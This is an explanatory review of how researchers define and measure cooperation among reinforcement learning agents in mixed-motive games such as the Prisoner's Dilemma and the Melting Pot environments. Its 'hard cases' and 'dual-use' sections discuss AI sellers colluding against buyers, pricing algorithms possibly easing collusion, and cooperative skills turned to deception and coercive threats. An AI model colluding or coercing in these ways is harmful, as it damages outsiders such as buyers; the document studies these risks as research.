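# Prosocial abilities of reinforcement learning agents in mixed-motive environments and how to measure them

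## Mixed-motive games and the agents that learn in them

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Fishing crews that share a lake all want the stock to last, but each crew also wants the biggest catch. Chess is not mixed-motive, because one player's win is the other's loss, and neither is carrying a sofa upstairs with a friend, because both people want the same thing.

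Researchers use mixed-motive games to study reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. An agent may do well in such a game because it has prosocial abilities, meaning it can serve others as well as itself when the situation calls for it. It may also do well because it is fast and accurate at the task and takes advantage of partners who do the work. Two agents that differ in this way can get the same score, so measuring prosocial abilities takes more than adding up reward.

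The most familiar mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) gives it the following payoffs, shown for one player because the game is symmetric.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 (reward) | 0 (sucker) |
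| Player defects | 4 (temptation) | 1 (punishment) |

Defecting gives a player 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Because defecting always gives one more point, two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Equivalently, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3.

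The Prisoner's Dilemma is one example of a social dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which each player is tempted to defect although all do better if all cooperate. In a two-player game, each player receives R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (temptation) and the cooperator receives S (sucker). Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), better than being exploited (R > S), and better than taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, fear or both. Greed is present when a player gains by exploiting a cooperator (T > R), and fear when a player facing a defector does better by defecting too (P > S).

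| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In Stag Hunt, nobody gains by betraying a cooperative partner, because hunting the stag together gives each player 4 and defecting gives only 3. A player defects only when it doubts that the other will cooperate. In Chicken, a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, but two defectors get nothing, so a player who expects the partner to defect should give way and take the 1. An observer who sees only that an agent defected therefore learns little about the agent, which in Stag Hunt may simply have been cautious.

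A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) notes the standard result that a Prisoner's Dilemma played once has one such equilibrium, mutual defection, while the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many. These include both players always defecting and both playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. In theory, lasting cooperation between selfish players is therefore possible but not guaranteed, and whether it emerges depends heavily on how they learn.

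### Cooperation as a policy

To bring the games closer to real situations such as fishing on a lake, where no single action is labelled "cooperate", researchers use Markov games, in which the players share a world that changes as they act. At each step the world is in some state, which might include where everyone stands and which apples are ripe. Each agent observes part of that state and picks an action, such as stepping forward or turning left. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and all the agents' actions together, and each agent receives its own reward. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, which is one run of the game from start to finish. The Prisoner's Dilemma played once is the special case of a Markov game with only one state.

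During training an agent usually aims at a discounted version of its return,

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_i^t\right],$$

where $r_i^t$ is agent *i*'s reward at step *t* and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. With the common setting of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of one received now.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the designer of such a world attaches rewards to physical events, such as eating an apple, rather than to joint strategies such as cooperating. Cooperation has to show up in the agent's policy, its mapping from observations to actions, and it may take dozens of small moves that mean nothing on their own.

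In 2017, Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps in Gathering, a two-player game in which players collect apples that grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward in itself, but removing the rival leaves the shooter alone with the apples. The team measured defection by how often agents fired the beam. Agents became aggressive when apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time, but mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful.

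To check whether Gathering was a social dilemma, the researchers treated policies from the peaceful conditions as cooperators and policies from the aggressive ones as defectors. They paired these policies in every combination and averaged the rewards to estimate T, R, P and S. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. A Markov game that passes this test is a sequential social dilemma. The test depends on how much beam use the researcher counts as defection, and it leaves policies in between unclassified.

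In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are near it at the moment of capture. Wolfpack can also yield Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, yet when the team gave the agents larger neural networks, they defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The effect differed because the harder behaviour to learn is defection in Gathering, where an agent must hit a moving rival, and cooperation in Wolfpack, where the wolves must hunt as a pair. The payoff table leaves out this difference in difficulty. A peaceful agent in Gathering may therefore just lack the skill to hit its rival, and distinguishing this lack of skill from prosocial behaviour is the central difficulty in measuring prosocial ability.

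A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so a Schelling diagram replaces it. The diagram plots one player's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. Suppose five neighbours can each contribute to a shared well. Each contribution subtracts 3 from the contributor's payoff and adds 2 to the payoff of each of the five neighbours, including the contributor.

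| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from cooperating | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Return from defecting | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The defector's line is always one point above the cooperator's, so each neighbour prefers to defect. But both lines rise as more of the others cooperate, and five cooperators get 7 each, while five defectors get 0. The diagram shows fear at the left end, where no one else cooperates and a neighbour gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, and greed at the right end, where everyone else cooperates and the payoffs are 8 and 7. In a game like Stag Hunt, the two lines cross, so the better choice depends on how many others one expects to cooperate.

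*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses such diagrams to define sequential social dilemmas for any number of players. The conditions carry over from the two-player case. Mutual cooperation must be better for a player than mutual defection and better than cooperating while others defect, and fear, greed or both must be present. The lines of a complex game can't be worked out on paper, so the team trained agents and plotted their measured returns. In a game about cleaning a shared water source, they forced some agents to free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the others a small bonus for the group's success.

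### Learning from one's own reward

The kind of reinforcement learning agent used here starts with no knowledge of its environment. A neural network turns the pixels it receives into an action, and at first the actions are close to random. The agent learns by adjusting the network based on the rewards that follow.

Agents commonly learn in one of two ways. In Q-learning, which the agents in Gathering used, a network estimates how much long-run reward will follow each action. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward received plus the highest estimate for the new situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one so that it keeps exploring. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. Both methods use only the agent's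 own reward unless the researcher adds something else.

In independent learning, each agent has its own network, learns from its own experience, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. An agent that tries cooperating in the first hour of training may find that its partners respond very differently than they would in the tenth hour.

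Independent learners often end up defecting, partly because of timing. An agent gets a reward as soon as it eats an apple, but the benefit of cleaning a river arrives later, in another part of the map, and everyone shares it. Hughes and colleagues (2018) describe this as a credit assignment problem, in which the agent has to connect a short-term gain with a long-term loss despite a lot of noise. Even an agent that made the connection would still face the collective problem, because its cleaning helps free riders as much as itself.

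For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the pull towards defection exactly. Their players cooperate with probability *p* after the partner has cooperated and with probability *q* after the partner has defected. The difference, *r* = *p* − *q*, is the degree of reciprocity. Let cooperation cost the giver *c* and bring the receiver *b*. If player 1 cooperates in a share $x_1$ of all rounds, player 2 cooperates in a share $x_2 = q_2 + r_2 x_1$, and player 1's average payoff is

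$$b x_2 - c x_1 = b q_2 + (b r_2 - c)\,x_1.$$

More cooperation by player 1 therefore raises its own payoff only if $r_2$ exceeds *c*/*b*. In the table with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3, so cooperating breaks even only if the partner's probability of cooperating is at least about 33 percentage points higher after player 1 cooperates than after it defects. Tit-for-tat has *r* = 1, well above this threshold. A partner who always cooperates has *r* = 0, as does one who always defects, so a selfish learner drifts towards defection against either of them.

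Wolfe and Plotkin then simulated 2,500 such learners, which started from random strategies and each adjusted to raise their payoff against the whole population. Forgiveness collapsed first in every run. When all the agents learned at the same rate, the population ended up always defecting, with payoffs near zero. When the learning rates differed widely, it instead reached generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and sometimes overlooks a defection. The slow learners had kept their high reciprocity while cooperation was unprofitable, and this made cooperation profitable again for the rest. The model is far simpler than a game with maps and pixels, since a strategy is just two numbers and each agent has exact information about which changes would raise its payoff. It therefore explains how learning tends to change strategies better than it predicts which strategy a deep network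 will end up with.

Other results also suggest that defection is not inevitable. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes work in which two learners reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on their learning rate and discount factor. They defect when they ignore experience or give little weight to future rewards. The effect of this weight depends on the game, however. In Gathering and Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues found that agents defected more readily when they gave future rewards more weight. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings rewards only later.

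In the richer games, unmodified, self-interested agents still generally fail to learn to cooperate. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues cite a series of papers reporting this failure in social dilemmas. Researchers have usually responded by changing the agents' objectives, for instance by adding a preference for fairness.

### Four environments

Most examples in later sections come from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games for testing how trained agents get on with partners they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the collection. The rules below follow the enlarged edition described in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022). The physical part of each game, meaning its map, objects and rules, is called its substrate. By default an agent sees a window of 11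 by 11 squares, mostly in front of it, so it never sees the whole map.

**Clean Up** has seven players, an orchard and a river. A player gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. As it rises, apples grow more slowly, and past a certain level they stop growing. Players can clean the river, but the cleaning tool has a short reach, so they must leave the orchard to use it. Each player is therefore tempted to stay in the orchard and let others clean. Players can also fire a beam that removes whoever it hits from the game for 50 steps.

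This dilemma is hard for learning agents. Agapiou and colleagues trained several standard algorithms on it for a billion steps per agent, and only the versions that learned from a reward shared across the group did significantly better than random play. Across the whole suite, however, sharing the reward made results worse on average. People can do better. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had groups of five play a version of the game, and the groups succeeded when players could identify one another but failed when everyone was anonymous.

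**Allelopathic Harvest** has 16 players and 348 berry plants, at first split evenly between red, green and blue. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. This probability is 0.00058 at the start and triples to 0.00174 if the players replant the entire field in one colour. Every player gains from a single colour, but they disagree about which, because eight get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other eight get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other.

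A player earns more by giving way on colour than by leaving the field mixed. If players eat whatever ripens, in equal shares, a player that prefers red earns about 2.25 times as much in an all-green field as in the mixed field, and 4.5 times as much in an all-red one. Each player is therefore tempted to hold out for its favourite colour. It is also tempted to let others do the planting, since planting takes time away from eating. Players can also zap each other. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark, and a second hit within 50 steps deducts 10 points and removes the target for another 25 steps. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) introduced the game, with 24 players and five colours, to study how groups settle on a convention.

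**Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena** puts the classic game on a map with eight players. They pick up green items, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits another with an interaction beam, the game rewards both based on what the two are carrying. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, so greed is 2 instead of 1 as in the table at the beginning, while fear is the same.

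The choice is a matter of degree, because the proportions of items in a player's inventory serve as the probabilities of a mixed strategy. Every player starts with one item of each colour. A player who adds three green items holds four green and one red, so it cooperates with probability 0.8. If it meets a player who has added three red items, it receives 0.84 on average and the other receives 3.84. Both then leave the map for 50 steps and start again with one item of each colour. Players cannot see each other's inventories, but they can watch what others pick up and choose whom to approach. They are tempted to collect red items and look for someone who has been collecting green.

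**Territory: Rooms** has nine players, each starting in its own room. A player claims a wall by painting it. The paint dries after 25 steps, after which the wall gives its owner a reward at random times, on average once every hundred steps, for as long as the claim stands. Staying in one's own room and painting its walls is easy and gives everyone a steady reward. But a player can also break out, because two hits with the beam permanently destroy a wall. Two hits on another player remove it for the rest of the episode and free all its walls to be claimed.

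An invader may gain far more than its share, but it leaves its own room undefended, which gives the neighbours a reason to move in. The fighting can then spread, and destroyed walls never come back. Cooperation in this game mostly consists of not attacking, whereas in Clean Up it requires work on behalf of the group. An agent that has never learned to break through a wall will therefore look just as peaceful as one that can but does not.

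## What makes an agent's behaviour prosocial

People who call an agent cooperative may mean different things. In Clean Up, they might mean an outcome (the group ended the episode with plenty of apples), a behaviour (this agent left the orchard to clean the river), a willingness (it gives weight to what the others earn) or an ability (it can tell when cleaning is worthwhile and keep a fair arrangement going). One is often present without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

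### Outcome, behaviour, willingness and ability

An outcome is cooperative if the group did well compared with what could have happened. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) describes cooperation as a set of actions that benefits the players jointly when a worse result was possible. If the river in the game Clean Up never became polluted, all seven players could eat their fill without cooperating. The evidence for a cooperative outcome is therefore every player's returns and an estimate of what they would have earned otherwise.

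A behaviour is cooperative if it lowers the agent's own reward and benefits others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. To show this in a game played on a map, a researcher needs a record of what the agent did and an estimate of what every player would have earned if the agent had acted differently. One way to estimate this is to rerun the game with the action disabled, much as Hughes and colleagues removed some agents' ability to clean. Agents can also reach a cooperative outcome without sacrifice, as in Stag Hunt, where a player who joins a willing partner gives up nothing.

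Willingness means having a social preference, so that the agent's choices give weight to other agents' rewards. A selfish agent may clean the river because the others will return the favour, and its behaviour will look the same as a generous agent's as long as they do. Evidence of willingness therefore comes from choices where the agent can change others' rewards by giving up a known amount of its own reward, and gets nothing in return. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). The propensities it lists include willingness to help, but also spite, vengefulness and attachment to a particular idea of fairness.

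An agent has a cooperative ability if it can find and sustain mutual gain when the situation calls for it. A single success is weak evidence of this. The agent has to succeed with different partners in many situations that need the ability. Researchers also have to know how well it does where the ability isn't needed, because skill at picking apples could otherwise explain the result. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) follows this approach by labelling each test scenario with the abilities it demands and estimating how likely an agent is to meet each demand.

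Willingness and ability are easy to confuse because both affect how an agent behaves. An agent has ability without willingness if it plays tit-for-tat only because doing so increases its own reward. Another agent may be willing but unable, for example if it cares how many apples the others get but can't find its way to the river it must clean for apples to grow.

### Cooperative intelligence

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to pursue its own goals successfully while also raising social welfare, across many environments and with many partners. This was the working definition behind the 2023 Melting Pot contest, in which teams trained agents for the four games described above and the organisers scored the agents with unfamiliar partners.

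The wording comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who compared definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To turn this into mathematics, they let a reward signal stand for the goal and considered every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum,

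$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_\mu V_\mu^{\pi},$$

where $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. The weight $w_\mu$ is larger for simpler environments, meaning those that a shorter program can describe. As *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out, the measure puts no restrictions on how the agent works inside, so a few hand-written rules and a large neural network face the same standard. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) adds that the measure is purely theoretical and unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

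Trivedi and colleagues made the idea practical by replacing the infinite set of environments with 51 held-out scenarios. They also added other agents and social welfare, but welfare did not enter the score. For a scenario with *N* players, of whom *m* belong to the focal population (the agents being tested), the two quantities are

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{focal}} R_i, \qquad \text{welfare} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i,$$

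where $R_i$ is the expected return of player *i*. The organisers normalised the scores and averaged them across scenarios to rank the teams.

An agent can score higher by behaving less prosocially. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, against a partner who always cooperates. If it cooperates, it scores 3 and the two players' total welfare is 6. If it defects, it scores 4 but total welfare is only 4, which makes defecting the less prosocial choice.

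The organisers relied on their choice of scenarios to prevent this. Trivedi and colleagues say they used only scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, made the stronger claim that agents must cooperate to get a high return, for instance by sanctioning defectors. A scenario can easily meet the weaker condition without meeting the stronger one, and some entries did earn high returns by favouring their own group.

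*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how a contest between agents built on language models measured cooperation. The contest uses only settings in which an agent does well if, and only if, it takes opportunities for mutual gain. Its designers divide the strategies in each setting into cooperative and non-cooperative ones beforehand, and score an agent by the share of players who end up cooperating together. This avoids having to add up different agents' rewards, but the score depends on how well the designers judge which strategies are cooperative.

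These definitions take an agent's goals as given and concern how it pursues them, so an agent can meet them without caring about anyone else. Dafoe and colleagues also take goals as given, and leave the question of what an agent should want to alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the preferences that people intend.

### What cooperation takes

Dafoe and colleagues group the capabilities needed for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They explain the grouping with small games, each showing a different way cooperation can fail.

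Understanding means considering the consequences of one's actions, how others will behave, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. Imagine two researchers choosing between problems C and D. The first is happy with either problem as long as they work together, and the second always prefers C. If both choose C, they get 1 each. Suppose the first researcher doesn't know the second's preference and thinks both choices equally likely. Their expected payoff is then 0.45 for C and 0.5 for D, because working alone gives them −0.1 on C and 0 on D. They therefore choose D and get 0, while their colleague gets 0.5. If they had known their colleague's preference, they would have chosen C and both would have got 1.

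An agent can have understanding in this sense without reasoning about anyone. Tit-for-tat, for example, works because it suits how partners tend to respond. It returns cooperation and readily retaliates, which deters defection. Understanding can also hurt cooperation. If two players know how many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma remain, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

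In Stag Hunt, players can fail to cooperate even though they know each other's payoffs. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, two stag hunters get 1 each, a lone stag hunter loses 1.2, and anyone who hunts hare gets 0. Hunting stag is the better choice only if a player thinks the other is at least 55% likely to join in. Communication can make players confident enough to do so, because a player who says "stag" and is believed can expect the other to hunt stag, and then wants to hunt stag too. Communication is less useful in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way and has a reason to ignore or mislead the other. Dafoe and colleagues also classify teaching under communication.

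Talk doesn't help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, since each player does better by defecting whatever the other promises. The players need commitment, a way to make promises or threats binding. An unconditional commitment to cooperate would fail, because the partner could still get 4 by defecting. But if a player can commit to cooperate exactly when the partner does, the partner gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, which removes the dilemma. Agents can make such commitments through contracts, a reputation worth keeping, or a trusted third party that decides for them.

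Institutions are the rules and expectations that shape what a group does. They include conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, and norms, which add approval or punishment from others. Laws and voting systems are more formal examples. This category differs from the rest because an institution belongs to a group, although a single agent can learn a convention, follow it or punish those who break a norm.

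The grouping classifies problems rather than skills that can be measured separately. Reciprocity, for example, requires an agent to understand how its partner will respond, and the agent's threat to answer defection with defection also works as a commitment. An agent that fails a test of reciprocity may therefore lack either understanding or the ability to commit, and the result doesn't show which.

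### Hard cases

An agent that cleans the river with six others who do the same is cooperative under all the meanings of the word, but the agents in this table are cooperative under only some of them.

| Agent | Outcome | Behaviour | Willingness | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates even with exploiters | Higher total, no mutual gain | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Helps its group at an outsider's cost | Good for the group | Towards the group | Towards the group at most | Yes, within the group |
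| Helps by accident | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Could cooperate but declines | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Colludes with another seller against buyers | Good for the sellers | Towards the other seller | Unclear | Yes |

An agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 0 against a defector, who gets 4. Their total is twice what two defectors would get, so the agent has raised welfare. But it would have been better off defecting, so the gain isn't mutual, and always cooperating gives the defector no reason to change. Wolfe and Plotkin's selfish learners drift towards defection against this kind of partner. The contest's definition excludes the agent because it fails to achieve its own goals, and Trivedi and colleagues wanted agents that antisocial partners could not exploit too much. Smith and colleagues similarly look for patterns of cooperation that resist non-cooperative strategies.

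Whether helping one's group at an outsider's cost counts as prosocial depends on how welfare is measured. Suppose three agents would earn 4 each, but two of them can remove the third and earn 7 each. The total rises from 12 to 14, so the contest's definition, which uses the total, would count this as promoting welfare. Trivedi and colleagues chose the total for simplicity and mention two alternatives. Nash welfare, the product of the returns, falls from 64 to 0, and Rawlsian welfare, the worst-off player's return, falls from 4 to 0. If the two attackers are the tested agents, the contest's score rises from 4 to 7, and it could rise even if the total fell.

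Accidental help is common early in training, when an agent acts almost at random and may clean the river without having learned what cleaning does. Judged by its effects, this is as prosocial as deliberate cleaning. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar problem with intelligence, using the example of a player who is offered twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and gets each by answering "yes". Unknown to the player, a "yes" in the thirteenth round is fatal. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive, but only by luck. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should, at least on average, reward the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows.

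Averaging over many scenarios removes this kind of luck, but it doesn't help when an agent's habits happen to suit all of them. For example, an agent may be peaceful only because it never learned to fire its beam. A test can expose such an agent only if at least one scenario rewards firing, for instance at a player who keeps eating without ever cleaning.

The reverse case is an agent that could cooperate but declines. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) formally defines a group's ability to achieve something together as requiring only that suitable strategies exist, even if the agents never adopt them, perhaps because coordinating takes too much effort. By this standard, the agent has the ability to cooperate, but no one can observe it. Legg and Hutter say the same about the intelligence of an agent with no wish to act, and add that such intelligence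 has no practical consequence.

When an agent maximises its own reward, a researcher can often bring out its hidden ability to cooperate by rewarding cooperation. An agent that then cooperates had the ability all along, and one that doesn't may still be able to learn it. The contest tested finished agents with unfamiliar partners and gave them no further training, so a low score there is stronger evidence of what an agent can do now than of what it could learn to do.

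Colluding sellers have every ability that cooperation needs. Suppose two sellers can supply a good at a cost of 2 per item, five buyers would each pay up to 10 for one, and another five would each pay up to 5. If competition pushes the price down to 2, all ten buy and together gain 55, while the sellers make nothing. If the sellers agree to charge 10, only the first five buy. The sellers make 40 between them, the buyers gain nothing, and total welfare falls by 15. Each seller is tempted to cheat, because charging 9 would attract all five buyers and raise its profit from 20 to 35, so sellers who keep to the agreement have solved a real social dilemma.

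The contest's definition excludes this collusion only if the buyers count as players. If the designer makes them part of the substrate's rules, with no rewards of their own, welfare appears to rise from 0 to 40. Dafoe and colleagues accept that collusion is cooperation among the sellers and treat it as one of the harms that better cooperation can cause. They cite work in economics and law suggesting that pricing algorithms may make collusion easier, even without explicit communication.

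### The dual-use objection

Collusion harms people outside the cooperating group, but cooperative abilities can also harm the partner. An agent that understands what others want can find their weaknesses. If it knows how to appear honest, it can deceive them, and if it can make binding promises, it can also make binding threats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, commitment solved the problem and gave each player 3. In Chicken, with the earlier payoffs, a player who commits to defecting gets 4 and leaves the other to choose between 1 and 0. Research that improves these abilities may therefore help agents coerce each other as much as it helps them cooperate.

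Dafoe and colleagues reply that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative ability probably do more good than harm. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, and they expect this direct effect to outweigh the harm to outsiders in most cases. They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when two chess players train equally hard, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Finally, they argue that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than smaller, parasitic ones. The argument about cancelling out doesn't apply when only one side has learned to make credible threats, and Dafoe and colleagues say that the balance of good and harm depends on the social context.

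A more cautious reply is to favour research on abilities that help cooperation more than they help harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation calls this differential progress on cooperative intelligence. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin discussed how to measure it at one of the Foundation's seminars in early 2022. Dafoe and colleagues suggest some candidates. Non-binding communication may favour cooperation, because listeners can ignore it if they keep losing from it. Reputation systems and hardware that verifies what a machine has observed make honesty easier without making lies more convincing. Contracts may be safer than one-sided commitments, since every party has to agree to them.

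This last suggestion protects only the people whose consent is needed. The two colluding sellers, for example, could both consent to a contract that hurts the buyers. It is also hard to remove coercion from cooperation entirely, because groups often need punishment to deter free riding. The Foundation gives punitiveness as an example of a trait that can support cooperation in one setting and conflict in another.

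Researchers do not yet know how far they can advance the helpful uses of an agent's abilities without also advancing the harmful ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks for definitions and measurements that separate the two. The organisers of the Melting Pot contest did not separate them in advance. They listed deception and stubbornness alongside reciprocity and teaching as cooperative behaviours they expected the four games to bring out.

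## What group outcomes show and what they hide

A cooperative outcome is easier to measure than cooperative behaviour, willingness or ability, because a researcher needs little more than a record of each player's rewards over time. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that all the methods it covers for mixed-motive games rely on the group's total return, and that most studies add a measure of how the group earned or shared it.

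### Four measures of a group

Researchers still use four measures that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced. Their agents collected apples that grow back faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby, and never grow back once a patch is bare. An agent could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. For *N* agents with returns $R_i$ in an episode of *T* steps, the measures are efficiency (*U*), equality (*E*), sustainability (*S*) and peace (*P*):

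$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i, \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_{i} R_i},$$

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i, \qquad P = N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i.$$

Here $t_i$ is the average step at which agent *i* collects a reward, and $d_i$ is the number of steps it spends out of the game. Researchers average the results over many episodes.

Efficiency is the group's total return per step. Suppose four agents harvest apples for 100 steps. If each agent collects 10 apples, or if one collects 37 and the others collect 1 each, the total is 40 and efficiency is 0.4.

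The two groups differ in equality, which is one minus the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of income inequality, and here it compares each agent's return with every other agent's. In the first group all the differences are zero, so equality is 1. In the second, the agent with 37 apples is 36 ahead of each of the other three. The formula sums the differences, counting every pair twice, which gives 216, and divides by 2 × 4 × 40 = 320. The Gini coefficient is therefore 0.675 and equality is 0.325.

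Equality, measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, depends on group size. *Trust-ya* (2021), which describes a game for studying small groups, points out that the Gini coefficient for *N* players is at most 1 − 1/*N*, when one player takes everything. Equality therefore can't fall below 0.25 among four agents but can fall to 0.083 among twelve, so researchers should be careful when comparing groups of different sizes. Equality also ignores how much there is to share, so four agents with one apple each score 1, the same as four agents with a hundred apples each.

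Sustainability is about 500 if a group collects apples at a steady rate throughout a 1,000-step episode, and about 100 if it strips the orchard in the first 200 steps. The formula averages over agents rather than apples, which can be misleading. Suppose one agent collects 37 apples, at step 50 on average, and the other three agents each collect their only apple at step 900. Sustainability is then (50 + 900 + 900 + 900)/4 = 687.5, well above the score for steady collection, even though the average apple was collected at about step 114.

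Peace is the average number of agents still in play. With twelve agents and 1,000 steps, 48 hits that each remove an agent for 25 steps reduce peace from 12 to 10.8. Hughes and colleagues used a beam that fined its target instead of removing it. With such a beam, peace would stay at its maximum however often the agents fired, because it measures only removals.

The four measures can move in different directions. Perolat and colleagues' agents acted at random when training began, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its highest level. After about 900 episodes, the agents harvested so well that they emptied the orchard around halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. Efficiency and sustainability began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above their original levels.

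Peace fell steadily during this recovery. The agents had learned to shoot each other, and each hit removed one harvester for 25 steps, which gave the apples time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. Fighting among agents can therefore make a group efficient and sustainable.

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It kept the others out of part of the map, harvested there sustainably and earned more than they did. An agent with exclusive access to apples has a selfish reason to preserve them, and agents trained alone also learned to harvest sustainably. High sustainability therefore shows that the apples were managed well, but not that any agent left some for others.

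### Who produced the total

You can't tell from a good total which agents produced it, which Tešić and colleagues call the attribution problem. Suppose four agents play a simplified version of Clean Up, in which one always cleans and three always harvest. Each harvester collects 12 apples if the cleaner is present and none otherwise. The cleaner gets nothing, yet the total is 36 and equality is 0.75, which seems respectable.

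One remedy is to record agents' work as well as their rewards. Hughes and colleagues tracked how much agents contributed to cleaning. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) measures labour as the share of steps agents spend cleaning, and applies the equality formula to labour too. In the example, equality of labour is 0.25, the lowest possible value. But time spent cleaning is only a proxy for contribution, since an agent may clean where the river is already clear.

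The Shapley value, a tool from cooperative game theory, divides the total according to what each agent adds. Let $v(S)$ be the total that a coalition *S*, meaning any subset of the *n* agents, would earn without the rest. The Shapley value of agent *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the sum covers all coalitions that leave out agent *i*. Equivalently, imagine the agents joining one by one in a random order. Each gets credit for the rise in the total when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

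In the example, a harvester adds 12 if the cleaner joined before it and nothing otherwise. The cleaner joins before any given harvester in half of all orders, so each harvester's value is 6. The cleaner adds 12 for each harvester already present. On average, 1.5 of the three harvesters are present when it joins, so its value is 18. The four values add up to the total of 36, and the cleaner's value is half of that total even though its own return is zero.

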